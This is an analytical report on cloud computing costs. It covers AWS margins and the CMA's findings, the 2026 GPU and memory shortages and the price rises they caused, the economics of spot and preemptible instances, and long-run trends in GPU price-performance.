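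These profits come from all of AWS, including storage, databases, data transfer and AI services, so the margin on an ordinary instance may be higher or lower.

The companies disputed parts of the method. AWS wanted its brand and other intangible assets to count as capital, which would lower its return. The CMA found too little evidence that most of these met its criteria, and including the intangible assets AWS had gained by buying other companies changed the return by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The measure least favourable to the CMA's case counts all the assets reported for AWS and deducts no debts. Even on that measure, the return was 23% to 29% each year from 2020 to 2024.

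Microsoft objected that providers had lengthened the assumed life of their servers, which raises reported profit without any real change. When Google raised its assumption from four years to six, Google Cloud's margin for 2022 went from −11% to −7%. The CMA replied that a longer life also keeps more capital on the books, so the return on capital changes little. This is a good reason to trust returns on capital more than margins when looking for a trend.

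### Why a constant margin doesn't slow the trend

A constant margin, like a constant discount, changes the level of prices but not how fast they fall. If the cost of some computing work falls from $1.00 to $0.50 in ten years, a provider with a 25% margin halves its price from $1.33 to $0.67, and one with a 50% margin halves its price from $2.00 to $1.00.

Margins slow the growth in work per dollar only while they are rising. AWS's margin rose from 25% in 2017 to 37% in 2024, which by itself raises prices by 19%. If AWS had kept the lower margin, work per dollar over the decade to 2025 might have risen 3.6-fold instead of threefold with Graviton, and 2.4-fold instead of twofold without it. The doubling time would be 5.4 years instead of 6.3 with Graviton, and 8.0 years instead of 10 without it. For margins alone to reduce a 32-fold gain to a threefold one, AWS's margin would have had to rise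 from 25% to 93%.

Even the smaller effect may be an overestimate. AWS's return on capital fell between 2020 and 2024 while its margin rose, which suggests that it needed more capital for each dollar of revenue than before. AWS would then have needed part of the higher margin to pay for that capital.

Google is a clearer case of a provider keeping its gains. According to the CMA, Google Cloud's margin rose from −74% in 2018 to 14% in 2024. Its revenue per dollar of costs therefore doubled, from $0.57 to $1.16. Much of the early loss probably came from spending on sales staff and data centres that Google expected to need later, and the figures include its office software. But customers in 2018 were paying far less than the service cost to provide. As Google moved towards profit, it could lower its costs for years without having to lower its prices.

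The CMA found that some services became more expensive and others cheaper. In *Appendix F Pricing*, it tracked the prices of Microsoft's five largest cloud services from 2018 to 2022 and weighted them by revenue, which the AWS index couldn't do. The published version leaves out the price chart.

The investigation has so far led to modest changes. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* reports that in 2026 the regulator settled for promises from the cloud providers and planned a formal investigation only into Microsoft's productivity software. AWS and Microsoft extended free data transfer to British customers who switch services, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Free transfer makes leaving cheaper but doesn't lower the charge for a website's everyday traffic.

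### Fixed prices and prices that follow demand

AWS's prices for the same kinds of GPU have moved in opposite directions, depending on how customers paid. In 2025, AWS cut on-demand and savings-plan prices for some GPU instances by up to 45%. In 2026, it twice raised the price of Capacity Blocks, which let customers reserve GPUs for a fixed period of a day to several weeks.

AWS reviews Capacity Block prices every quarter and sets them according to the supply and demand it expects. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead and pay the reservation fee when they book. In January 2026, the price of a p5e.48xlarge, an instance with eight Nvidia GPUs, rose from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro. TradingPedia reports a July rate of $5.97 per GPU, or $47.76 for all eight. Together, the two increases of 15% and 20% raised the price by 38% in about half a year.

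AWS has also lowered these prices, once in 2024 and twice in 2025. But it has promised not to raise on-demand and savings-plan prices, so it may be reluctant to cut them when it expects a shortage, because a cut would be hard to reverse.

The GPU cuts are an exception to Steinert and colleagues' statement that no on-demand price on AWS has fallen since 2018. They probably meant only the instances in their main analysis, which don't include GPUs.

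The size of the improvement between hardware generations may also explain why AWS would cut GPU prices and leave CPU prices alone. A new Graviton or Intel generation offers only about 15% more work per dollar, so an old CPU instance stays fairly attractive at its old price. An old GPU instance loses customers sooner if its successor is much better value. AWS then has to lower the price or leave machines idle, which raises the cost of each hour it does rent. In the earlier example, that cost rose by a third when utilisation fell from 80% to 60%.

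Some providers change their on-demand prices. Nebius, which specialises in renting out GPUs, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% in October 2026, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). Spot prices move with demand at every provider that offers them.

### The memory shortage and OVHcloud

Memory became scarce because AI chips need a lot of it. OVHcloud's chairman Klaba explains in *Public Cloud* that the three main manufacturers moved production from the standard memory used in ordinary servers to the high-performance memory that AI chips use. OVHcloud builds its own servers and buys memory directly from the makers. By the summer of 2026, it was paying six times as much for memory as a year earlier.

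The largest of the resulting price increases in news reports, 87%, applies only to OVHcloud's newest gaming servers, which customers rent as whole physical machines (Sayer, 2026, *Grand prix*). The newest high-end business servers went up by 59%, the newest cheaper models by 40% to 49%, and older models by 26% to 37%. Extra memory for newly ordered servers had already gone up by 127% in July. Older servers had smaller increases, as one would expect if OVHcloud had bought most of their memory before the shortage.

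For virtual machines, the increase comes from the change in billing. From October 2026, OVHcloud charges separately for the local disk on its newest instances and for the public internet address, both of which used to be included. At the rates Klaba gives, this adds about €0.01 an hour to an instance with a 50 GB disk and €0.06 to one with 400 GB. A customer's bill rises by 1.4% to 21.9%, with the largest percentage increases on small instances.

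OVHcloud also reduced its discounts for commitment, to 15% for one year and 30% for three. New plans guarantee the percentage discount but not the price it applies to, so customers who commit for three years may still see their bills rise. Klaba says the company's committed prices used to be about a third of the market leader's and are now about half. If the leader's prices didn't change, that means an increase of around 50%, far more than the 21.9%. Both ratios are rounded, so the true figure could be quite different, but the smaller discounts clearly add to the increase. A list of instance prices would not show the smaller discounts, just as it would not have shown the larger discounts of 2017.

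AWS buys memory in the same market but hasn't raised its on-demand prices. A provider can hold out for a while because the servers it already uses were bought at the old prices. In the server example, if memory becomes six times as expensive, a new server costs twice as much. If a provider replaced a fifth of its servers each year and kept charging $1.33, its margin would fall from 25% to 16% after one year and 6% after two, and it would be making a loss after three.

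A shortage also leaves fewer servers idle. If utilisation rises from 80% to 90%, the margin after the first year is still 25%. A provider with a large margin can wait longer, and the big providers have larger margins than OVHcloud. The CMA estimates OVHcloud's gross margin on its public cloud at 40% in 2024, compared with 71% for Microsoft Cloud. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs such as servers and electricity, but before research and marketing. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's figure includes software.

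### Have ordinary instances become more expensive?

AWS and Google did not raise the posted prices of existing CPU instances in 2026. AWS's increases applied only to Capacity Blocks. *Precios de Google Cloud en 2026* (Blanco, 2026) reported in late September that prices for Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service, were unchanged. However, Google doubled its charge for data sent over some direct network connections in North America, from $0.04 to $0.08 per gigabyte, and raised the price of one type of GPU instance in Europe and Asia.

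Microsoft's prices are less certain. In June 2026, TradingPedia wrote that it was still unclear whether Microsoft or Google would follow AWS in raising prices for reserved GPUs. It is also unconfirmed whether Microsoft has raised prices for ordinary instances or left them unchanged.

A customer's costs can rise anyway, because AWS charges more for new generations and capacity is hard to find. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* reports that data centres used to install one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, but AI agents are moving the ratio towards one to one. At that ratio, the same number of GPUs would need four to eight times as many CPUs.

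In May 2026, AWS managers reportedly told their engineers to waste less CPU capacity so customers would have enough. Engineers who used to get an instance within hours were waiting for days. By November, Amazon had sold most of its large commitments through 2027 and part of those for 2028. According to InfoQ, customers of other providers reported similar difficulties.

When a price can't rise, a shortage affects customers in other ways, such as making them wait or settle for a different machine. Suppose a company wants 100 m8g.2xlarge instances at $0.359 an hour but can get only 80, and rents 20 m8i.2xlarge instances at $0.4234 instead. Its average price rises 3.6% to $0.372, although neither posted price has changed. It also has to maintain its software for two kinds of processor. An index of posted prices would miss both the higher average price and the extra maintenance.

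### Telling a shortage from a new trend

A temporary shortage raises prices once, after which they should fall at the old rate or faster, while a change in the long-run trend makes them fall more slowly year after year. The two are easy to confuse over a short period. Suppose the price of a unit of work falls by 10.4% a year, as on AWS with Graviton, and a shortage adds 20% at the end. Measured over the last five years, the price falls by 7.1% a year, and performance per dollar appears to double every 9.5 years instead of every 6.3. Measured over ten years, it appears to double every 7.6 years. A study that ends in 2026 should also give its result for a period that ends before the shortage.

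This shortage can't have caused the measured slowdown on AWS, because the slowdown came first. Steinert and colleagues used prices from October 2025, before the increases of 2026. AWS had also raised the price of its general-purpose Intel line by 5% with the m7i, well before memory became scarce. Among the new instances with higher prices, the m9g of June 2026 is the most likely to have been affected by the shortage. It costs 9% more than the m8g, but AWS may have raised the price mainly because the chip is faster.

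The end of the GPU shortage will probably show up first in the price of Capacity Blocks, because AWS adjusts that price every quarter and has lowered it before. For ordinary servers, memory prices are a similar early sign. The on-demand price of an existing CPU instance hardly ever changes, so it isn't a useful indicator.

The more important test for CPUs is the price of the first generation AWS launches after component prices fall. If that generation offers much more than 15% extra work per dollar, the shortage affected customers only temporarily. If the new instances stay expensive, providers are keeping the savings, and their returns on capital should rise.

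This second outcome is plausible because AWS seems to price each generation relative to the previous one, so a price increase during a shortage could last long after the shortage ends. Amazon has already sold most of its large commitments through 2027, so a clear answer is unlikely before 2028.

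## How much do spot and preemptible discounts save, and do they change the trend?

Spot instances often cost 50% to 80% less than on-demand ones, and customers keep most of that saving if their work can stop and restart. Switching to spot at a 60% discount cuts costs by about as much as eight years of progress has for AWS's on-demand customers. After the switch, costs fall no faster than before, and they rise if the discount shrinks.

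### Why providers sell spare capacity cheaply

Demand for cloud computing goes up and down, so providers keep more servers than their customers usually rent. An idle server costs the provider almost as much as a busy one. In the earlier server example, the on-demand price is $1.33 an hour and electricity costs $0.10. If the provider rents out an idle server at 60% off, it earns $0.53 and pays at most $0.10 more for electricity, so it gains at least $0.43 an hour.

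The discount would hurt the provider if every customer took it, but customers who need reliability keep paying full price because they can't risk losing the machine. When Google began to sell its spare capacity in 2015, it also limited each machine to 24 hours. Paul Nash, a Google product manager, told InfoQ (2015) that the limit was a reminder to expect interruptions. Google didn't want customers to get used to machines that usually ran for days.

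### Amazon's auction and its replacement

AWS launched spot instances in December 2009 as an auction. *Expanding the Cloud* (2009), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes the rules. Customers set a maximum hourly price, and AWS ran their instances while the spot price was below it and shut them down when the spot price rose above it. All customers paid the same spot price, regardless of their bids.

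Suppose AWS had room for three instances and received bids of $0.10, $0.08, $0.06 and $0.05. The three highest bidders got instances. *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, by George, Wolski and colleagues, says all three paid the lowest winning bid, $0.06. *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*, a post on AWS's blog by Chelupati and Pary, says they paid the highest losing bid, $0.05. Under either rule, if a new customer bid $0.09, the $0.06 bidder lost the instance and the price rose for the other two.

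A high bid therefore made an interruption less likely without directly raising the price. But spot prices could jump far above the on-demand level. On one day in January 2016, the spot price of a c4.8xlarge in Northern California went from less than $1 an hour to $22.08 and stayed there for about six hours. George and colleagues doubt any customer would have paid this, since they give the on-demand price as $1.19. They suspect AWS set the spot price itself to keep the instances empty.

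AWS announced the end of the spot auction on 28 November 2017 (*Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model*, 2017). Since then, it has set spot prices itself and adjusted them gradually to long-term supply and demand. Customers can still set a maximum price, but AWS warns that doing so leads to more frequent interruptions (*Spot Instance interruptions*). AWS normally gives two minutes' notice before it takes an instance back. It also advises customers to prepare in case the warning comes too late (*Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions*).

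### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Google chose a fixed price instead of an auction. Nash (2015), in *Introducing Preemptible VMs, a new class of compute*, promised 70% off the standard price and 30 seconds' notice before shutting a machine down. Google still offers preemptible machines, which have a 24-hour limit, but their successor, Spot VMs, has no such limit. Both now cost the same. According to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*, customers pay nothing if Google takes the machine back within a minute of its creation.

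Microsoft's spot price on Azure varies with demand but never exceeds the standard price. Customers can set a maximum price and lose the machine if the spot price rises above it, or set no maximum and lose the machine only when Microsoft needs the capacity.

| Scheme | How the provider sets the price | Notice | Largest advertised discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS spot | Adjusts it gradually | 2 minutes | 90% |
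| Google Spot VMs | Publishes a spot price for each machine type | Up to 30 seconds, with an optional 2-minute warning in preview | 91% |
| Azure Spot | Varies it by region and machine type | 30 seconds | 90% |

The providers' interruption rates aren't comparable because they cover different periods. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* gives eviction rates per hour, so a rate of 10% means a 10% chance of losing the machine in the next hour. Chelupati and Pary report that AWS interrupted an average of fewer than 5% of spot instances over 30 days. A machine with a 5% chance of eviction every hour would have a 97% chance of eviction within three days.

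AWS publishes current spot interruption rates only in five bands, from under 5% to over 20%, and doesn't disclose how it chooses which instances to interrupt. *Simulating Dynamic Cloud Marketspaces* (2025) tested which features are associated with high interruption rates. Instance type had the strongest association, at 0.38 on the study's scale, so customers can reduce their risk by choosing instance types carefully but can't predict interruptions well.

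### What an interruption costs

The spot price understates the cost of the work because customers also pay for time that produces nothing useful. If they pay for 100 hours and must repeat 10 of them, they get 90 hours of work. The effective price is therefore

effective price = spot price / share of paid time that yields useful work

With a 60% discount, a customer pays 40 cents for computing that costs $1.00 on demand. If interruptions destroy 10% of the work, the effective price rises to $0.40 / 0.90, or 44 cents, and the saving falls from 60% to 56%. The table gives the saving for other cases.

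| Discount | No work lost | 10% lost | 25% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 7% | −40% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 47% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 78% | 73% | 60% |

Spot stops being worthwhile when the share of work lost to interruptions equals the discount. A large discount can therefore make up for many interruptions, but a 30% discount allows for only a few.

How much work a customer loses depends mostly on the length of the job. Suppose the chance of eviction is 10% in any hour and the job must start again from the beginning after each interruption. If L is the length of the job in hours, then

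expected paid time = (e^(λL) − 1) / λ, where λ = −ln(1 − 0.10) = 0.105

| Length of job | Expected paid time | Saving at a 60% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 8.1 minutes | 60% |
| 1 hour | 1.05 hours | 58% |
| 8 hours | 12.6 hours | 37% |
| 24 hours | 110 hours | −83% |

Preemption barely affects an eight-minute job, but a 24-hour job costs 83% more than it would on demand because it rarely finishes without interruption. The break-even job length is about 15 hours.

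Checkpointing, or saving progress at intervals, solves most of this problem. Each interruption then wastes, on average, half the time between checkpoints plus the time to restart. At the same eviction rate, interruptions come about every 9.5 hours. If the 24-hour job saves its progress every hour and takes six minutes to restart, it loses 0.6 hours out of every 9.5, or about 6%. The cost saving is then 57%, before counting the time spent writing checkpoints.

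Not every program can do this, and adding the feature takes programmers' time. *Data-Intensive Supercomputing in the Cloud* (Warren, Skillman and colleagues, 2016) puts the cost of skilled labour at about $100 an hour, so a 40-hour week of programming costs $4,000. A customer saving 56% on one m8g.2xlarge would have to run it for about 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous use, to earn that back. A company with hundreds of instances would earn it back within days.

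### Which jobs can use spot

Spot and preemptible machines best suit jobs made up of many small, independent tasks with no strict deadline. In 2009, AWS suggested using them for video conversion and web crawling. Google's Chrome security team used preemptible machines to test the browser with random inputs. Warren and colleagues, mostly at the satellite imaging company Descartes Labs, divided the Earth's surface into 43,000 squares and made a cloud-free image of each. The job ran on 400 preemptible machines for eight hours and cost $1,000, or about a cent per vCPU-hour. When Google took a machine back, another could redo the square it had been processing.

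Spot interruptions destroyed little work in one genomics project. *Accelerating Cloud-Based Transcriptomics* (2025) describes a program that needs about eight minutes per file and can't save its progress. It ran on r7a.2xlarge spot instances, which AWS offered at 50% to 60% off. AWS interrupted the instances five times while the program processed 1,000 files. Even if each interruption had destroyed a whole file's work, the loss would have been 0.5% of the total, plus the time to load a large index into memory on each new instance.

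The researchers conclude that a low interruption rate matters more to them than a bigger discount. On cost alone, this is true only in extreme cases. An instance at 60% off would have to lose more than a fifth of its work to cost more than one at 50% off that loses 1%. With eight-minute files, that would take very frequent interruptions or a very slow index. Avoiding delays may still be a good reason to prefer the instance that is interrupted less often.

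Spot instances are less suitable for jobs that need many machines at once. If a simulation runs on 100 machines, each with a 1% chance of eviction per hour, there is a 63% chance that at least one is evicted in any given hour. Spot is also a bad fit for a database with only one copy of its data. A website can use spot if it runs on many interchangeable machines. Duolingo, the language-learning company, combines spot with reserved instances and adds on-demand ones when spot capacity runs short.

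Customers with steady work should compare spot prices with committed prices, because a commitment also lowers the price and carries no risk of interruption. If spot is 60% off the on-demand price and 10% of the work is lost, it saves 56% compared with on-demand but 37% compared with a savings plan at 30% off. If the spot discount falls to 30%, the savings plan is the better choice.

### Prices after the auction

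George and colleagues measured how spot prices changed when AWS ended the auction. They compared prices in AWS's four main US regions during the 90 days up to the end of October 2017 with those during the 90 days from 30 November. They weighted each price by how long it lasted and removed the extreme prices they thought AWS had set to keep instances empty.

| Region | Average change in price | Median change |
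|---|---|---|
| Virginia | +37% | +3% |
| Ohio | +43% | +30% |
| Northern California | +61% | +20% |
| Oregon | +59% | +9% |

The averages overstate the increase. If one price doubles and another halves, the average change is +25%, although the two changes cancel out. The medians are a better guide and suggest a modest rise in most regions.

Prices for ordinary CPU instances hardly changed at first. On average, general-purpose instances became 5% cheaper and compute-optimised ones 4% more expensive. Prices rose much more for storage-optimised instances (66%) and those with GPUs or other accelerators (64%).

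CPU prices rose later, in 2018. The researchers compared the periods before and after 1 August and found increases for many general-purpose and compute-optimised instances. In Oregon, the m4.xlarge, m5.12xlarge and c4.xlarge each rose by 5.4% or 5.5% in all three of the region's availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate spot capacity. Supply and demand are unlikely to have changed by the same amount in each zone, so AWS probably raised these prices by a set percentage.

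George and colleagues argue that spot instances also became less reliable, because customers could no longer protect themselves with a high bid. AWS, however, says interruptions became much rarer. Both may be right. The average customer may have had fewer interruptions, while those who had carefully calculated their bids lost control over the risk.

### The squeeze of 2022 and 2023

Spot discounts can disappear within months. Blaze's (2023) USENIX conference talk, *when clouds stop raining discount$*, describes how this happened to Duolingo. In early summer 2022, AWS began interrupting many more of the company's Intel-based c5d instances. Duolingo moved its largest services to the Graviton-based c6gd, which was cheaper and had more spare capacity. Between January and April 2023, the spot discount on Graviton instances fell from 60% to zero. The spot price therefore rose to 2.5 times its earlier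 level, although neither the hardware nor the on-demand price had changed.

Blaze could only guess why the discount disappeared. Other companies may have moved to Graviton for the same reasons as Duolingo, a large new customer may have taken the capacity, or AWS may have needed it. If the first guess is right, the discount disappeared partly because it attracted other companies.

Other customers noticed the change too. In the talk, Blaze cites two posts from May 2023. Pauley's tests in *Farewell to the Era of Cheap EC2 Spot Instances* showed that interruptions within a ten-minute period had quadrupled. The other post reported discounts of 30% to 60% on most instances, with larger discounts on older and slower ones.

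Average spot prices across all regions rose by 21% at AWS and 108% at Azure from 2022 to 2023, and fell by 26% at Google, according to Cast AI's *Spot Instance Pricing*. Cast AI sells software that moves customers between spot instances, so it benefits when prices look unstable. The Azure average includes some ARM-based machines whose prices rose about elevenfold, while prices for most of the other general-purpose machines listed in the report rose by 31% to 91%.

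A 21% price rise is equivalent to a discount shrinking from 60% to 52%, a much smaller change than Duolingo saw. Cast AI even found almost no change in the average price of the c6gd, the family Duolingo had moved to. A worldwide yearly average can hide a sharp rise that lasts a few months in one region, so it is a poor measure of the risk to a customer who depends on one instance type in one place.

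By the time of Blaze's talk, spot prices had started to fall in some availability zones, and the new c7a instance type was available at 90% off.

### Discounts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison publish *AWS Spot Price History* (2025), a monthly updated archive of AWS's spot prices in all regions. It contains only spot prices, so calculating a discount requires the on-demand price from another source. RunsOn, a company whose software runs tests of customers' code on AWS, lists both prices for each instance. The table combines three of RunsOn's examples with other measurements from these two years.

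| Date | Instance and region | Spot discount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | r7a.2xlarge, genomics project | 50–60% |
| 20 May 2026 | i4g.16xlarge, Singapore | 69% |
| 20 May 2026 | m6in.12xlarge, Tokyo | 82% |
| 10 June 2026 | m9gd.12xlarge, Frankfurt | 60% |
| December 2026 | Cheapest with 2 vCPUs and 8 GB, Virginia | about 64% |

The last row compares the spot price of $20.44 a month in vmprices' *AWS spot prices by region* with the on-demand price of an m6g.large, about $56 a month. The spot price includes a small disk, so the true discount is slightly larger.

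The five examples show that large discounts still existed in 2026, even on the m9gd on the day AWS launched it. They can't establish an average, and the last one favours spot because it uses the cheapest instance of its size. Chelupati and Pary gave 70% to 90% as typical savings after the 2017 change. Most of the newer examples are below that range, which may mean that discounts have shrunk since then, though AWS had a reason to present its new system favourably.

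The archive also shows that the spot discount doesn't apply to software licences. In a sample from February 2023, an m5n.4xlarge in one Frankfurt zone cost $0.346 an hour with ordinary Linux and $0.476 with Red Hat's version. The $0.13 difference was the same in another zone and on a larger instance, so the licence makes up more of the bill as the hardware gets cheaper.

Spot customers who can choose their location and machine size save more. In December 2026, the cheapest spot instance with two vCPUs and 8 GB cost $5.66 a month in Hyderabad and $23.14 in central Canada. Unlike on-demand prices, spot prices don't rise in proportion to machine size. In central Canada, an m5.xlarge cost only 20% more than an m5.large, despite having twice the vCPUs and memory. AWS treats each size in each zone as a separate pool of spare capacity, so one size can be plentiful while another is scarce.

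Spot prices were low in a year when customers had trouble getting even on-demand instances. One possible explanation is that AWS adjusts spot prices slowly, so a shortage may lead to refused requests and interruptions before it raises the price. Another is that AWS was holding back capacity for on-demand customers, as InfoQ reported, and could rent it out as spot until they needed it. In either case, a customer may see a 60% discount but be unable to use it for long.

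### A lower price level, not a faster trend

A discount lowers the price of computing once. To express this in years of progress, suppose work per dollar triples every ten years, as it did for AWS customers who moved to Graviton. At a discount of d, a dollar rents 1 / (1 − d) times as much, so

years of progress = 10 × ln(1 / (1 − d)) / ln 3

A 60% spot discount multiplies work per dollar by 2.5, as much as 8.3 years of improvement would. If interruptions destroy 10% of the work, the gain falls to 7.4 years. With the same loss, a customer who already had 30% off through a savings plan gains the equivalent of about four years. On Intel and AMD instances, where work per dollar doubles more slowly, in ten years, the discount without interruptions equals 13 years of improvement.

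Switching from on-demand to spot gives a customer a one-time saving, and from the next year their performance per dollar improves at the underlying rate again. A price series that starts with on-demand and ends with spot mixes that saving with the trend and makes progress look too fast. A series can also make progress look too slow. The table shows the gains that different series would show over ten years in which the available hardware's work per on-demand dollar triples.

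| Prices at the start and end of the series | Apparent gain in work per dollar | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand, then on-demand | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Spot at 60% off, then spot at 60% off | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| On-demand, then spot at 60% off | 7.5 times | 3.4 years |
| Spot at 60% off, then spot at 45% off | 2.2 times | 8.9 years |
| Spot at 80% off, then spot at 60% off | 1.5 times | 17 years |

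When the spot discount shrinks from 60% to 45%, a customer pays 55 cents instead of 40 for computing that costs $1 on demand. This 37.5% increase cancels almost three years of improvement in performance per dollar. Spot customers therefore see a less steady trend than on-demand customers, even when both rent the same machines.

Google's early preemptible prices are an example of a growing discount that looks like progress. In May 2015, the n1-standard-1 cost $0.050 an hour on demand and $0.015 as a preemptible machine, according to Google Cloud (2015). In August 2016, Google cut the preemptible price to $0.010, which Basilyan, in *Preemptible VMs now up to 33% cheaper*, describes as 80% off, so the on-demand price was still $0.050. The preemptible price fell by 28% a year, close to the pace of the old doubling every two years, but only because the discount grew from 70% to 80%.

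Basilyan attributes the cut to better algorithms and the growth of Google's cloud, so it reflected a real improvement in how Google used its servers. But this kind of improvement has a limit. For discounts to turn a threefold gain in ten years into the 32-fold gain of the old trend, a customer who now pays 40% of the on-demand price would have to end up paying less than 4%. AWS advertised discounts of up to 90% in 2017, and its *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing* still gives the same maximum.

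Wider use of spot could temporarily lower the average price customers pay. If a company moves half of its computing to spot at 60% off, its bill falls by 30%. But the whole market can't move to spot, because the spare capacity exists only when other customers pay for the rest. As more customers want it, the discount shrinks or interruptions increase.

### The $0.84 teraflop-hour

Warren and colleagues' paper contains a very low price for cloud computing that depends on the preemptible discount. They ran LINPACK, a standard test of numerical speed, on two of Google's n1-highcpu-64 machines, which together reached 1.21 teraflops, or 1.21 trillion floating-point operations per second. Each machine cost $0.51 an hour, so the price of one teraflop for an hour was

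2 × $0.51 / 1.21 = $0.84

Google discounted preemptible machines by just under 80% across its range, according to TechTarget's *Google preemptible VMs reduce cloud costs with a catch*. An hour of computing that would have cost about $4.20 without the discount cost about a fifth as much with it.

The test set-up also matters. A September 2016 cost table in the same paper implies a price of only about $0.58 per teraflop-hour. In a separate test on a single 16-core machine, each core did 25.5 billion operations per second, compared with 18.9 billion when two larger machines worked together. Two measurements from the same team thus differ by almost a third, although both include the discount.

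Warren and colleagues compare the $0.84 with $1,749 for ASCI Red, a supercomputer that the US government bought for $46 million in 1996 dollars. They find an improvement of over 2,000 times in 20 years, or a doubling every 1.8 years. With the on-demand price, the improvement is about 400 times, or a doubling every 2.3 years. The ASCI Red figure leaves out operating costs, which a cloud price includes, so the comparison understates progress in that respect.

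Over a shorter period, the same discount can reverse the result. If work per dollar tripled in the ten years after the test, the on-demand price would fall from $4.20 to $1.40 per teraflop-hour. That would look like a 67% increase from the earlier discounted price of $0.84. With a 60% spot discount, the later price would be $0.56, and work per dollar would appear to have grown 1.5 times instead of tripling.

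## Have GPUs and other AI chips kept getting cheaper?

AI chips have kept improving in performance per dollar, and they have improved faster than server CPUs. Estimates of how long performance per dollar takes to double range from 1.7 to 4.8 years for AI chips, compared with about six to thirteen years for server CPUs. Much of the recent gain comes from circuits for the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, and programs that need high precision have gained much less.

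### What a GPU does differently

A CPU has a moderate number of powerful cores, each able to run any program quickly, even one in which every step depends on the last. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units. Groups of these units apply the same instruction to different numbers at once. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has up to 16,896 units for 32-bit arithmetic (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

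This design suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications and as many additions for every word or part of a word it processes. The outputs don't depend on one another, so thousands of units can work on them at once.

In 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs, which process small matrices as a whole. Each first-generation tensor core could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An ordinary GPU core does one of each per cycle.

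AI forecasts therefore depend more on accelerator prices than on CPU prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that developers do the vast majority of AI training on very few GPU models.

### AI Impacts' investigation of 2017

Over the 25 years before 2017, computing became ten times cheaper about every four years, and many AI predictions relied on that trend continuing. AI Impacts examined whether it had, focusing on GPUs because they offered the most computing per dollar. The cheapest popular CPU it checked cost about $0.71 per billion FLOP/s, Google's AI chip about $0.95, and the largest supercomputers about $3.

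AI Impacts found two usable sources of data. One was Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. These lists give theoretical peak speeds, which chipmakers calculate from a chip's specifications, and prices that appear to be the makers' recommended prices at launch. Among the cheapest chips for their speed, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar had risen by between about threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten years, equivalent to a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years.

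The other source was PassMark, whose website ranks GPUs by measured performance per dollar. AI Impacts collected old copies of PassMark's list of the 50 best-value GPUs from the Internet Archive. It followed the 95th percentile, roughly the third-best chip, because the highest scores appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors. Performance per dollar at that level doubled every 3.7 years, equivalent to a tenfold gain every 12 years.

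The agreement between the two sources is reassuring because they measure both speed and price differently. PassMark uses its own benchmark for speed and takes prices from the date of each list, so an old chip could move up the ranking after a price cut.

Neither source showed progress slowing between 2011 and 2017. It looks slower only against the older trends, which were a tenfold gain every four years over the previous 25 years and every eight years over the previous 75. Either progress had slowed before 2011, or the older trends looked faster because they used different measures of performance. Grace (2017), who summarised the investigation on the AI Impacts blog, thought the different measures were probably not the explanation.

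AI Impacts set cloud prices aside partly because renting computing power cost roughly a hundred times as much as buying the hardware. It also thought that the cost of computing power might have little influence on cloud prices, in which case their trend would be weak evidence about hardware prices.

The investigation also described problems with its data. Some sources reported "FLOPS" without explaining how they had measured them. Two versions of the benchmark Geekbench gave results that differed by a factor of five. Many chips had no clear launch price. The researchers found many of their mistakes only because a result looked unbelievable, so they expected the remaining mistakes to bias the data towards believable results.

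Such errors matter more over a few years than over many decades. Grace points out that a long-run trend covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can still be visible in very rough data, but errors in the data could hide half an order of magnitude of recent progress.

### Epoch AI's 470 GPUs

Epoch AI later used a much larger dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It combined 223 GPUs from the Median Group, another research organisation, with 413 from an academic study, then removed duplicates and chips from before 2006. The GPUs' 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

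For the 26 GPUs in the dataset that researchers commonly used for machine learning, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years. The uncertainty interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from the overall trend could be due to chance. Epoch AI also suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories spending more on better chips over time. It considered about 2.5 years the more reliable figure.

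Epoch AI's third result helps explain why AI Impacts found slower progress. When Epoch AI kept only the GPU with the highest FLOP/s per dollar in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years, or 9.8 years for a tenfold gain. AI Impacts also looked at the best-value chips, and its range for a tenfold gain starts at 10 years. Typical GPUs improved faster than the best-value ones, so the gap between them narrowed.

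### A slowdown after 2015?

Coyle and Hampton used the same 470 GPUs but adjusted prices for inflation and allowed the trend to change in 2015. Their results, converted from base-10 logarithms, show that the cost of a 32-bit FLOP/s fell by about 28% a year before 2015, doubling price-performance every 2.1 years, and by about 17% a year afterwards, doubling it every 3.7 years. The later rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 23% a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 2.7 years.

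AI Impacts' finding of no slowdown doesn't contradict this, because its data included only about two years after the bend.

The slowdown may partly result from measuring only 32-bit speed. Nvidia introduced hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. These circuits take up chip space that 32-bit units could use, so 32-bit speed could grow more slowly while AI work continued to get cheaper at the old pace. Coyle and Hampton used only 32-bit speed because Epoch AI had found similar trends for both formats. But Epoch AI had 16-bit figures for only 91 GPUs, and its confidence interval for their doubling time runs from 1.7 to 3.6 years.

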